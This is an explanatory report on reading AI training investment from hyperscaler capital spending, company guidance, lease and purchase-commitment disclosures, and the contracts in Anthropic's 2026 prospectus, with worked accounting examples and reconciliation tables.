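# Reading AI training investment from capital spending, company filings and financing deals

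## Who pays for AI computing and who must report it

Training an AI model means adjusting it on large amounts of data until it performs well. For the most capable models, this takes many thousands of specialized chips in large data centers. The developers of these models, called frontier labs, include independent companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and units of larger groups, such as Google DeepMind. Few of them publish what they spend on training, but most of the money passes through companies that must publish accounts because they sell shares or bonds to the public. Researchers and governments read those accounts for evidence of how much the labs are investing in new models. Because the accounts are meant to help investors judge profits and debts, companies report spending in them by accounting category rather than by how the chips were used.

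### The path of a dollar

When a business pays Anthropic to use its Claude models, Anthropic records the money as revenue. Money from an investor instead goes on Anthropic's balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes, as share capital or debt, and the investor records an asset. Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) lists such assets in a single balance-sheet line for non-marketable securities, mostly stakes in private companies, which totaled $68.7 billion at the end of 2025.

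The largest AI labs are planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits, according to *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. So they need investors' money, but they may not spend it soon after raising it. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, the blogger Zvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A funding round is therefore weak evidence of what a lab spent on training that year.

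The lab next pays for computing capacity, or compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The rent is an expense in the lab's accounts and revenue in the cloud company's. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If the lab has agreed to rent compute in future years, the contract can appear before any rent does, as a purchase commitment in the notes to the lab's accounts and as backlog (contracted sales still to deliver) in the notes to the supplier's.

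The cloud company needs servers and a building with a power supply. It may own the building or lease it from a data-center owner, which records the rent as revenue and may have borrowed heavily to build. When the cloud company buys chips from a seller such as Nvidia, it records the purchase as capital expenditure and the seller records a sale.

A cloud company usually buys chips before the AI lab starts paying rent for them. It uses cash from its other businesses or borrowed money, then recovers the cost through the lab's rent over several years. Alphabet notes in its annual report that months or years may pass between buying an asset and putting it into service. A chip seller's revenue in one year can therefore correspond to rent that a lab pays for years afterwards.

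Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and both, like Microsoft, also sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). A dollar that Google invests may therefore return to Google as cloud revenue. Alphabet acknowledges that it holds investments in companies with which it made commercial deals at about the same time, and that it must judge whether to account for the investments and the deals separately.

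### Renting and owning

An operating expense, such as a month's rent, reduces profit in the period when the company uses what it paid for. Capital expenditure, or capex, buys something that lasts for years. The company first records the purchase as an asset, which doesn't reduce profit, and then deducts the cost from profit year by year as depreciation. Alphabet generally depreciates servers and network equipment over six years and data centers and offices over seven to 40, starting only when the asset is ready for use. This delay helps explain why its depreciation in 2025, $21.1 billion, was less than a quarter of its capex.

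A separate set of terms describes what the chips do. R&D compute is all the computing a lab uses to develop models: experiments, data generation and all training runs. The final training run is the part of R&D compute that produces the released model. Inference means running a model after training, for customers or the company's own staff.

US accounting rules generally treat R&D as an immediate expense, and depreciation on a company's own equipment used for R&D counts as R&D expense, according to KPMG's *Research and development* (2025). The cost of training a frontier model therefore rarely becomes an asset on the balance sheet. One exception, according to Crowe's *How To Account for AI Spend Under U.S. GAAP* (2026), is that a company fine-tuning an existing model for its own use, with a settled method, may treat the compute for its production runs as an asset. Alphabet describes its capitalized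 software development costs as not material.

A hypothetical example compares renting with owning. A cloud company buys servers for $300 million, expects them to last six years, and rents them all to an independent lab for $80 million a year. The lab uses 60% of the machine time for R&D and 40% for customer inference. The final training run is part of R&D and takes 10% of total machine time. A technology group with an in-house lab buys identical servers and divides their time the same way.

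| $ million | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company: capex | 300 | 0 |
| Cloud company: rental revenue | 80 | 80 |
| Cloud company: depreciation | 50 | 50 |
| Independent lab: R&D expense | 48 | 48 |
| Independent lab: cost of serving customers | 32 | 32 |
| Technology group: capex | 300 | 0 |
| Technology group: depreciation in R&D expense | 30 | 30 |
| Technology group: depreciation in cost of serving customers | 20 | 20 |

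The final training run costs the lab $8 million a year, which is part of its $48 million R&D expense. The same run accounts for $5 million of the group's depreciation. The $3 million difference covers the cloud company's electricity, staff and profit. The group also pays for electricity and staff but records them separately from depreciation. Neither company has to publish the $8 million or the $5 million. A reader who treated the group's first-year capex as training investment would put that investment at $300 million, but R&D of every kind will use $180 million of it over six years.

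Companies mix the two patterns. Meta (2026) told investors that infrastructure, including payments to outside cloud companies, depreciation and running costs, would drive most of its expense growth that year. Anthropic is moving from cloud rental alone toward dedicated data centers and chips that it leases directly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026). Under a finance lease, which accountants treat much like a purchase on credit, the lab records the equipment on its own balance sheet and expenses part of its training cost over several years, as Google does.

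### The documents and how far to trust them

The table gives the usual position for companies that report in the United States. An audit is a check by an outside accounting firm.

| Document | Who produces it | How often | Audited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report (Form 10-K) | Public companies, by law | Yearly | Yes, the financial statements and their notes |
| Quarterly report (Form 10-Q) | Public companies, by law | After each of the first three quarters | No; the auditor makes a lighter review |
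| Earnings call | Most large listed companies, by custom | Quarterly | No |
| Prospectus (Form S-1) | A company about to sell shares to the public for the first time, by law | Once, with amendments | Full-year accounts yes, recent months usually not |
| Bond documents | A company or financing vehicle that sells bonds | At each sale | The terms no; any full-year accounts usually yes |
| Rating report | A rating agency, usually at the borrower's expense | When the borrower sells debt, then at reviews | No |

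An audit has limits even where it applies. Ernst & Young, which audits Alphabet, examined evidence "on a test basis" and concluded that the 2025 statements were fair in all material respects. Its opinion covers the statements and notes, but not management's expectation, elsewhere in the same document, that infrastructure investment would rise significantly in 2026. Audited depreciation also depends on management's estimate of how long a server will last.

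Quarterly figures come out sooner than annual ones but are checked less. Alphabet (2026), for example, marked the additional information on the last quarter of 2025 in its results release as unaudited. In May 2026 the SEC (2026), the US market regulator, proposed letting companies replace their quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) with a half-yearly one (Form 10-S). Quarterly reporting has been mandatory for more than five decades, and every company that now files a 10-Q could choose to switch, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026). Less frequent reports would make it harder to track an industry whose spending changes within months.

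Executives choose which figures to give on earnings calls. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Transcript* (2026), management said the unit cost of serving its Gemini models fell 78% over 2025. Accounting rules do not define that measure, so an outsider cannot calculate it from the financial statements.

A prospectus is often the first full account of a private lab's finances. Two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed in January 2026, and Epoch AI used their prospectuses to separate R&D compute from inference and staff costs. For Anthropic's 2025 spending, Epoch AI relied on press reports and called its own estimates somewhat speculative. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 left blank the total of its commitments and its table of contractual obligations. Draft figures also go out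 of date quickly. Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft rose from $31.4 billion in the confidential version that Reuters saw in September to at least $44.9 billion in the public version.

Bond documents specify what the borrower owes but often give little detail about what it will buy. Alphabet raised $37.3 billion from notes in 2025 for "general corporate purposes", which could cover chips, share buybacks or an acquisition. Documents from a financing vehicle that owns a single data center can be far more specific. A credit rating is an opinion about how likely the borrower is to repay. Zvi notes that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. The rating agency's reasoning can be more useful to outside readers than the rating itself because it sometimes describes contracts the borrower has not published.

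Private companies can have their accounts audited without publishing them. The reporter Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited statement for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified it. Cape Fear Advisors treat the statement as reported rather than filed, which is sensible because an auditor has checked the figures but OpenAI has not published them.

### The missing line

People who work on AI governance, the rules and institutions that steer AI development, want to know how much companies spend on training because a total compute bill can rise for different reasons. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI uses its compute both to develop models and to serve around one billion users. If its bill doubles, those users may be asking more questions, or the company may be preparing a much more capable model. Only the second gives early warning of what AI systems may soon be able to do, and a government that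 wanted to limit training would need to tell the two apart.

Accounting rules do not require companies to report AI training spending separately. Crowe notes that, as of August 2026, the US rules had no standard specific to AI. Companies do report R&D expense, but it covers far more than training. Alphabet's was $61.1 billion in 2025, which included salaries across the group and a compensation charge at Waymo, its driverless-car company.

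Alphabet publishes a narrower figure in *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*, where the line "Alphabet-level activities" shows an operating loss of $16.8 billion for 2025. This includes the staff and infrastructure costs of developing its general AI models, along with philanthropy, legal costs and some fines. The company formerly called the line "Corporate Costs, Unallocated", according to its *FAQs and General Information*. The line covers only "certain" shared AI research, so other AI development may be recorded elsewhere in the accounts. Total training cost could therefore be higher or lower than this figure.

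Anthropic's prospectus comes closer to showing training costs because it separates R&D from the cost of serving customers. But its R&D figure combines training with other research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Tom's Hardware reports that the company runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides the cost. The cost of the final training run is even harder to find. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to other research and experiments.

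A new US rule will require public companies to break down expense lines such as R&D in a note. Deloitte's *FASB Issues Final Standard on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses (DISE)* lists five categories: inventory purchases, employee compensation, depreciation, amortization of intangible assets, and a category for oil and gas producers. The lines on the income statement itself will not change, according to Deloitte's *Frequently Asked Questions About ASU 2024-03 on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses*. Alphabet must comply from its 2027 annual report, which should show how much depreciation falls within its R&D expense. That figure is a better clue to research computing than anything Alphabet publishes now, though it will also include depreciation on offices and other equipment. The rule will reveal less about a lab that rents its computing, because ordinary cloud rent belongs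 to none of the five categories.

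## Reading reported capital spending and company guidance

The most regular evidence on AI hardware is the capital expenditure (capex) of the hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centers. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier, according to a review of SEC filings in PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). The capex figures in the companies' own announcements add up to a different total, because the companies define capex differently.

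### Putting five companies on one basis

The procedure starts with the cash-flow statement, where the line for purchases of property and equipment shows how much cash a company paid for these assets during the quarter. Alphabet announces this figure as its capex, which was $51.4 billion for July to September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026).

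Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations produce minus its capital spending, so you can use it to check whether another company's capital spending figure is also a cash figure. Alphabet's operations produced $42.3 billion, and subtracting its capital spending of $51.4 billion gives the negative $9.1 billion of free cash flow that it reported. For the same months, *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives Microsoft's capital spending as $45.2 billion and its operating cash flow as $58 billion. Subtracting those gives $12.8 billion, but Microsoft reported free cash flow of $18.6 billion. The $45.2 billion is therefore not a cash figure, and Microsoft's free cash flow instead reflects the $39.4 billion in cash it paid for property and equipment.

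Microsoft's capex is higher than its cash payments because the capex figure includes $7.4 billion of finance leases. Microsoft counts the full value of a finance lease when it starts. Meta (2026) also includes finance leases in capex, but counts only the principal it repays during the quarter. A $10 billion lease repaid evenly over ten years would add $10 billion to Microsoft's capex in a single quarter and $250 million a quarter to Meta's.

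A company's capex growth rate can depend heavily on the measure used. Microsoft's announced capex rose 30% from its July–September 2025 level of $34.9 billion, while its cash payments doubled from $19.4 billion. The $34.9 billion included $11.1 billion of finance leases, according to Platformonomics' blog post *Follow the CAPEX* (2025). It also included about $4 billion of goods that Microsoft had received but not yet paid for.

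The next step is to add back any money the company deducted from its capex figure. Oracle forecast capex of about $70 billion for fiscal 2027 after deducting customers' prepayments, and $90 billion to $95 billion before deducting them. The higher range better indicates how much equipment Oracle will buy, while the lower figure shows how much Oracle must fund itself. Amazon deducts incentives and proceeds from equipment sales from the capex it uses to calculate free cash flow, according to Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026).

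Finally, comparing the companies requires aligning their dates. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June and Oracle's in May, while the other three companies use calendar years. Microsoft's quarters match calendar quarters, so its figures convert exactly. Its quarterly figures of $31.9 billion, $41 billion and $45.2 billion add up to $118.1 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Oracle's quarters end a month earlier than the others', so its figures can only approximate a calendar year.

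| Company | Latest quarter | Announced capex, $ billion | Cash purchases, $ billion | Cash purchases a year earlier, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | July–September 2026 | 77.3 | 77.3 | 34.2 |
| Alphabet | July–September 2026 | 51.4 | 51.4 | 24.0 |
| Microsoft | July–September 2026 | 45.2 | 39.4 | 19.4 |
| Meta | July–September 2026 | 34.9 | Slightly under 34.9 | Slightly under 19.4 |
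| Oracle | June–August 2026 | – | About 27 | About 9 |
| All five | | | 230.4 | 105.8 |

Amazon's latest figure comes from CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) and its earlier one from MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Meta (2025) reported the $19.4 billion, which includes lease repayments. The Oracle figures are the PYMNTS Intelligence totals minus the other four companies' figures. They therefore include any mismatch in definitions, such as Amazon's incentives, and could be wrong by a billion dollars or two. Four quarters at $27 billion would total about $108 billion, well above Oracle's forecast, so either Oracle bought an unusually large share of the year's equipment early or it will exceed the forecast.

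Some AI hardware is not counted as capex under any definition. In October 2025 Meta's finance chief said that construction costs at its Louisiana data center, which Meta had moved into a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl, would no longer count as capex. Platformonomics quotes her as saying that Meta records its 20% share of the remaining cost as another kind of investment. Alphabet is supplementing its own data centers with capacity from other cloud companies, according to S&P Global (2026), and records the expense as an operating cost. Alphabet also builds AI chips, called TPUs, for sale. Chips awaiting sale count as inventory, so the TPUs an AI lab buys never appear in Alphabet's capex.

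### Why Microsoft's forecast fell

In late July, Microsoft (2026) told investors to expect capex of about $175 billion in calendar 2026, down from the roughly $190 billion it had forecast in April. The reduction came from an accounting change, and Microsoft said its investment plans were otherwise the same.

From July 2026 Microsoft assumed that its data centers and offices would last 25 years instead of 15, which affects how it classifies leases. Under one of several tests in US accounting rules, a lease is a finance lease if it covers most of the building's remaining life, which companies commonly take to mean at least 75%. A 15-year lease on a new building covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life. More of Microsoft's future leases will therefore be operating leases, which it leaves out of capex even though it still occupies the buildings and pays rent.

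In October Microsoft lowered the forecast again, to about $170 billion, this time because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Microsoft expected some of that capacity to arrive in the first half of 2027 instead. Adding back the $15 billion gives about $185 billion on April's definition. The like-for-like reduction since April was about 3%, compared with 11% using the announced figures. The forecasts are rounded, so the 3% is approximate.

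### What the money buys

Servers become useful for AI soon after delivery, while a new building may take years to finish. In late 2025, Alphabet put the vast majority of its capex into technical infrastructure, according to the earnings call that Platformonomics quotes. About 60% of that went to servers and 40% to data centers and networking equipment. S&P Global reports the same split for Alphabet's planned 2026 spending. Applying this split to the latest quarter gives about $31 billion for servers. The other 40% covers buildings as well as networking equipment, including the links that let thousands of chips train one model together.

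Microsoft instead divides its capex by how long the assets last. Short-lived assets, mainly graphics processors (GPUs, the usual chips for AI) and general-purpose processors (CPUs), made up about half of its capex in July to September 2025 and about three-quarters a year later. Spending on them rose from roughly $17 billion to $34 billion, while total capex rose 30%. The category also includes CPUs for ordinary cloud customers, memory and storage, and replacements for old servers.

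The two kinds of spending also differ in how firmly they commit a company. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told analysts in July that chips have relatively short lead times, so the company could slow those purchases if demand changed. She said it could also change the timing of much of its construction. A building under construction therefore shows where a company could add computing power, but not how much it will install.

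Amazon's capex needs a further adjustment because the company also runs warehouses. Amazon said its February forecast for 2026 covered AI, chips, robotics and satellites. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for 78.5% of the company's capex in July to September 2025 but less than half in the previous quarter, according to Platformonomics. Applying either share to the whole year could produce an error of tens of billions of dollars. AWS also serves many customers who do not use AI. Amazon attributes the recent increase in its spending primarily to AI, which supports treating most of the growth, but not all of the spending, as AI investment.

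The companies give even less detail about which AI work the equipment will do. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said in February that most of the 2026 budget would go toward computing capacity for Google DeepMind and toward demand from cloud customers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Only the DeepMind portion is likely to go largely to model development, and she did not say how the money would be split. Microsoft listed research and development among four uses of its new processors in late 2025, along with cloud customers, its own applications and replacements. It describes its data centers as "fungible", meaning it can move capacity between uses, so even Microsoft may not know when it buys a chip how much of that chip's working life will go to training.

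Higher spending can also reflect higher prices. In April Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its $190 billion spending forecast to higher component prices. Without the price increase, the same purchases would have cost about $165 billion, so higher prices added about 15%. If the whole increase fell on short-lived assets, which were about two-thirds of Microsoft's spending at the time, those assets cost about 25% more. Microsoft mentioned higher memory and storage costs again in October but gave no dollar figure.

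Newer chips can offset rising component prices by delivering more computing power per dollar. Microsoft said that its own Maia 200 chip delivers 30% better performance per dollar than the newest hardware already in its data centers. An estimate of how much computing power a company has added therefore needs to adjust for both component prices and chip performance. Removing price increases from capex without allowing for better chips would understate the growth in capacity.

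### From payment to working capacity

Microsoft records equipment in capex when it receives the goods, and may pay for them in a different quarter. In January to March 2026, its capex excluding finance leases was $27.2 billion, but it paid $30.9 billion in cash because of this timing difference. In July to September 2025, it paid less cash than it recorded in capex. Alphabet reports capex on a cash basis, and its finance chief has warned that payment dates can make the figure vary.

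The equipment then needs installing. Microsoft uses "dock-to-live" time to mean the interval between a chip's arrival at a data center and its first use. Microsoft cut this interval by nearly 50% in its largest regions in the year to June 2026, and by about another 20% the following quarter for Nvidia's new GB300 systems. While the interval is getting shorter, working capacity can grow faster than purchases.

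Construction in progress, an item in the notes to many annual reports, is the amount a company has spent on assets not yet in use. A reader can estimate the value of assets entering service during a year by adding capex to the opening balance and subtracting the closing balance. If a company starts the year with $50 billion of construction in progress, spends $100 billion and ends with $70 billion, about $80 billion of assets entered service. The balance combines half-built data centers with servers awaiting installation, so readers cannot tell from it when new computing power will be ready.

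Depreciation is a later but firmer signal than capex, because it begins only when an asset is ready for use. Alphabet's depreciation rose 41% in the year to July–September 2025, to $5.6 billion a quarter, while its capex rose 83%. If the extra $1.6 billion a quarter all came from servers, which Alphabet depreciates over six years (24 quarters), it implies roughly $38 billion of additional servers in use. Buildings last longer and produce less depreciation per dollar, so if some of the increase came from them, Alphabet had added more than $38 billion of assets in use.

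This calculation fails if the company changes its assumption about how long servers last. Shortening the assumed life from six years to five raises yearly depreciation by 20%, even though the servers do the same work. In January 2025 Amazon made that change for some of its servers, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its servers' assumed life to five and a half years. In a comparison of the two companies' depreciation that year, these changes would have made Amazon's expansion look larger and Meta's smaller. A shorter assumed life can also mean that the company expects to replace its chips sooner, so more of its future capex will go toward maintaining existing capacity.

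### Guidance as a forecast

Guidance is a company's own forecast, and capex guidance usually covers the current year. The table shows how the forecasts changed. Alphabet's 2025 forecasts come from CNA's *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025), and its first 2026 forecast comes from Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. Amazon's revised 2025 forecast comes from Finance News Network's *Amazon shares jump 12% as cloud and AI spending fuel record results* (2025). Oracle's range before deducting prepayments was still in place in November 2026, according to aktiencheck's *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), an article from a German investor site.

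| Company and year | Successive forecasts, $ billion | Change in midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | 75 (February), 85 (July), 91–93 (October) | +23% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | 175–185 (February), 180–190, 195–205 (July, kept in October) | +11% |
| Amazon, 2025 | 118, 125 (October) | +6% |
| Amazon, 2026 | About 200 (February), 220 (kept in October) | +10% |
| Meta, 2025 | 66–72, 70–72 (October) | +3% |
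| Meta, 2026 | 130–145, 135–145 (October) | +2% |
| Microsoft, calendar 2026 | 190 (April), 175 (July), 170 (October) | −11%, or about −3% on April's definition |
| Oracle, fiscal 2027 | 90–95 before deducting prepayments | None by November |

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta raised their forecasts and never lowered them. The rows for Meta, and for Amazon in 2025, start with the forecast just before the October revision, so they may understate the change over the full year. Alphabet's first forecast of the year was too low by a tenth or more both times. Part of an increase may come from higher prices, as at Microsoft, so a 10% higher forecast does not necessarily mean 10% more computing power.

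Forecasts for the next quarter are closer but not exact. Microsoft forecast over $30 billion for July to September 2025 and spent $34.9 billion. It forecast over $40 billion for April to June 2026 and spent $41 billion. For the following quarter it forecast over $50 billion but spent $45.2 billion because of the late deliveries.

Late in the year, subtracting what a company has already spent from its annual forecast shows what it expects to spend in the final quarter. Meta's range implies $49 billion to $59 billion for October to December 2026, according to aktiencheck, at least 40% more than in the previous three months. Amazon's $220 billion forecast implies a drop. Amazon spent $43.2 billion in January to March, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), and $77.3 billion in July to September. If it spent at least as much in April to June as in the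 first quarter, the forecast leaves at most about $56 billion for the final quarter, so Amazon either made some of its purchases early or will exceed the forecast.

Outside analysts have done worse. CNA reports that Amazon's capex for July to September was about $20 billion above their estimates, even though the quarter had ended before the figure came out. Amazon kept its annual forecast, so the analysts may have misjudged the timing of the spending more than the total. According to S&P Global, analysts expected Alphabet to spend $187.8 billion on average in 2026 before it raised its range in July, which was below the bottom of the new range.

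Analysts' longer forecasts were further off. A Barron's analysis published by Mint (2026) found that analysts had raised their estimates of fiscal 2027 capex by an average of 183% across the five companies, compared with an average revision of 33% over the past decade. Alphabet's estimate rose most, from $82 billion to $301 billion, or 266%. The increases were 262% for Oracle, 162% for Meta, 147% for Amazon and 78% for Microsoft. These percentages measure how far the estimates moved, not whether the latest ones are right. "Fiscal 2027" also covers different months at different companies. Oracle's began in June 2026, so the company had already spent part of the money when Barron's did its analysis.

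Most of the companies have not given figures for their 2027 spending, only general descriptions. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects the company to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026. Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly", according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). Alphabet used similar words about 2026 in October 2025, and four months later its first numerical forecast for 2026 was about double its 2025 spending. This shows that such wording can refer to an increase of that size, but one precedent is not enough to predict that spending will double again.

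Forecasts have been too low during a period of rapid growth, but they could prove too high if demand weakens or investors become less willing to fund spending that exceeds the companies' operating cash. PYMNTS Intelligence reports that 52% of fund managers in a November 2026 Bank of America survey expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. If a company announces a cut, readers should first check whether it has changed how it treats leases, as Microsoft did in July, and then whether it has cancelled equipment or only delayed it.

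## Adding leases and purchase commitments that capital spending leaves out

A company that has contracted for computing power but not yet received it may report almost no capex. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by June 30 it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's newsletter article *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Contracts like these appear mainly in the notes to the accounts. Anthropic arranges its compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, so readers can learn from the notes that its capacity is due to grow a year or more ahead.

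### When a contract reaches the balance sheet

A lease commences when the owner makes the asset available to the tenant. Under US accounting rules, the tenant then records a liability for the payments it still owes, discounted for interest, and an asset for the right to use the equipment or building. This applies to both finance and operating leases. Before the lease commences, a large lease appears only in a note to the financial statements.

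Suppose a lab signs a five-year chip lease at $10 billion a year, paid at the end of each year. Until the chips are delivered, the lab lists the full $50 billion in the notes to its financial statements. On delivery, at an interest rate of 6%, it records a liability of about $42 billion. Both figures are correct, but the liability is about a sixth lower because it excludes $8 billion of interest.

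A purchase commitment is a contract to buy goods or services later, and signing one normally creates no liability. The buyer records cloud services as an expense as the supplier provides them, and records servers as an asset on delivery, when they count as capex. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) mentions $750 billion in "cloud liabilities" later in its headline, but the article says Anthropic had not booked any such sum as a liability.

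The notes matter most for companies that rent their data centers. At the end of November 2025, Oracle reported $248 billion of leases not yet commenced, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. Microsoft's note on leases not yet commenced is now the main advance sign of the buildings that its July 2026 accounting change keeps out of capex.

### The supplier's record of the same contract

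A US supplier reports its backlog as "remaining performance obligations" and records the revenue as it delivers. At the end of 2025 Microsoft reported a commercial backlog of $625 billion, about 45% of it from OpenAI. Amazon reported $244 billion for its cloud division, AWS, and Alphabet $240 billion for Google Cloud.

A jump in backlog may reflect a single contract rather than wider demand for AI. For example, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, which equals 45% of the whole AWS backlog at the end of 2025.

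Backlog generally leaves out any period that the customer can cancel without a substantial penalty. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, disclosed in its prospectus a contract for capacity in two groups of data centers, worth $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, and the customer is Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Multiplying the monthly price by the full term would give far more than SpaceX could properly count as firm backlog.

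Suppliers sometimes publish details that their customers don't. In July the data-center owner TeraWulf reported a 20-year lease to Anthropic of roughly 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky, with delivery across 2027 and 2028. Megawatts are a better guide to computing capacity than rent. But suppliers' filings don't list every contract separately. Cape Fear Advisors found a $6.8 billion Anthropic deal in a CoreWeave press release but not in any of CoreWeave's SEC filings.

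### The table that companies no longer have to publish

Until the SEC changed its rules in November 2020, most US-listed companies had to include a table of contractual obligations in their annual reports. The table had rows for debt, leases, purchase obligations and other long-term liabilities, and columns for payments due within one year, in one to three years, in three to five years and after five years. The SEC replaced the table with a requirement to discuss material cash needs from known contracts, reasoning that the financial statements already contained most of the information.

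That was largely true of debt and leases, but much less true of purchase obligations. US accounting rules require a schedule of future payments only for certain long-term purchase contracts, such as those that help finance the supplier's facilities. Companies can now choose the categories and time periods they use to describe the rest. This made it harder to compare companies just before purchase commitments for AI computing became very large.

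Some companies still publish a table of their commitments, but as of October, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) left both the table and the total of its committed spending blank. Journalists and analysts therefore added up the contracts themselves and arrived at very different totals.

### Which of Anthropic's contracts are firm

The firmest type of purchase contract requires a minimum payment regardless of use. Reuters reports that Anthropic has such a contract with Google and must pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. For example, if Anthropic used $100 billion of services by July 2033 under a $114.5 billion minimum, it would owe another $14.5 billion. Its contract with Amazon has similar terms.

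Cancellation rights can make the amount a buyer must pay much smaller than a contract's full value. Anthropic's deals with SpaceX could cost up to $120.5 billion. Tom's Hardware reports that SpaceX expects to deliver all the capacity in December 2026, at which point Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month. The initial periods end in January and March 2027, and Anthropic can then leave on 90 days' notice. If it gave notice as early as possible, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December onward, less than a fifth of the maximum. SpaceX can leave on the same terms, so Anthropic cannot count on having the capacity for a training run in 2028.

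Some contract sums are firm only if the supplier can build on schedule. Nscale, a smaller AI cloud company, can bill Anthropic only for capacity it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Lambda, another such company, has a contract worth about $41.3 billion, but either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda fails to secure a lease on the building in time.

Amounts described as "at least" are minimums that Anthropic may exceed, and those described as "up to" are caps that it may never reach. Its contract with the chip maker AMD has no fixed price, but Anthropic expects to pay $20 billion or more if it takes all the initial capacity. Adding minimums, caps and estimates together therefore gives neither the least Anthropic must pay nor the most it could pay.

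The table sorts Tom's Hardware's list of contracts from easiest to hardest for Anthropic to leave. An uncured breach is a serious failure that the supplier does not fix.

| Supplier | Amount, $ billion | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| TPU providers, including Google | 125–150, estimated | Delivery 2028–2031 | Exit terms not published; payment depends on the capacity made available |
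| AMD | Expected to exceed 20 | First capacity in 2027 | Only for AMD's uncured breach, but the sum is not fixed |
| Lambda | About 41.3 | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda lacks a building; otherwise for missed delivery or uncured breach |
| Nscale | Up to 44.6 | Into 2033 | Only for missed delivery or availability targets, or uncured breach |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | November 2026–May 2033 | Only for uncured breach, or for capacity not delivered |
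| Amazon | At least 110 | May 2026–April 2036 | Only for uncured breach; minimum due regardless of use |
| Google | At least 114.5 | April 2026–July 2033 | Only for uncured breach; minimum due regardless of use |
| Broadcom | About 161.2 | Five-year leases | Only on default |

The four firmest contracts, with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, come to $430.6 billion, a little over half of the $782 billion to $807 billion total. Adding Nscale and Lambda brings the share to about two-thirds. Certain defaults by Anthropic would make much of the remaining rent on the Broadcom leases due at once, according to CNA's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* (2026).

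### Reconciling the published totals

The first widely reported total was $518 billion, which Reuters took from a confidential draft of the prospectus in late September. It covers contracts with six partners: $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $84.5 billion for Musk's xAI (the SpaceX contracts in the table), $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $20 billion for AMD. Anthropic described about 80% of the total as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts add up to almost exactly that share.

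A month later Tom's Hardware added up the contracts in the public version and reached $782 billion to $807 billion. Three changes account for the whole difference:

| Step | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Six partners in the September draft | 518 |
| Larger amounts for SpaceX (+36.0), Microsoft (+13.5) and Google (+3.4) | +53 |
| Nscale and Lambda | +86 |
| Contracts named in the October prospectus | 657 |
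| Estimated TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 | +125 to 150 |
| Total | 782 to 807 |

Most of the increase came from contracts that can be canceled, depend on delivery or have only estimated values. The four firmest contracts grew by $17 billion. Comparing the two headlines could wrongly suggest that Anthropic's binding obligations had risen by more than half in a month.

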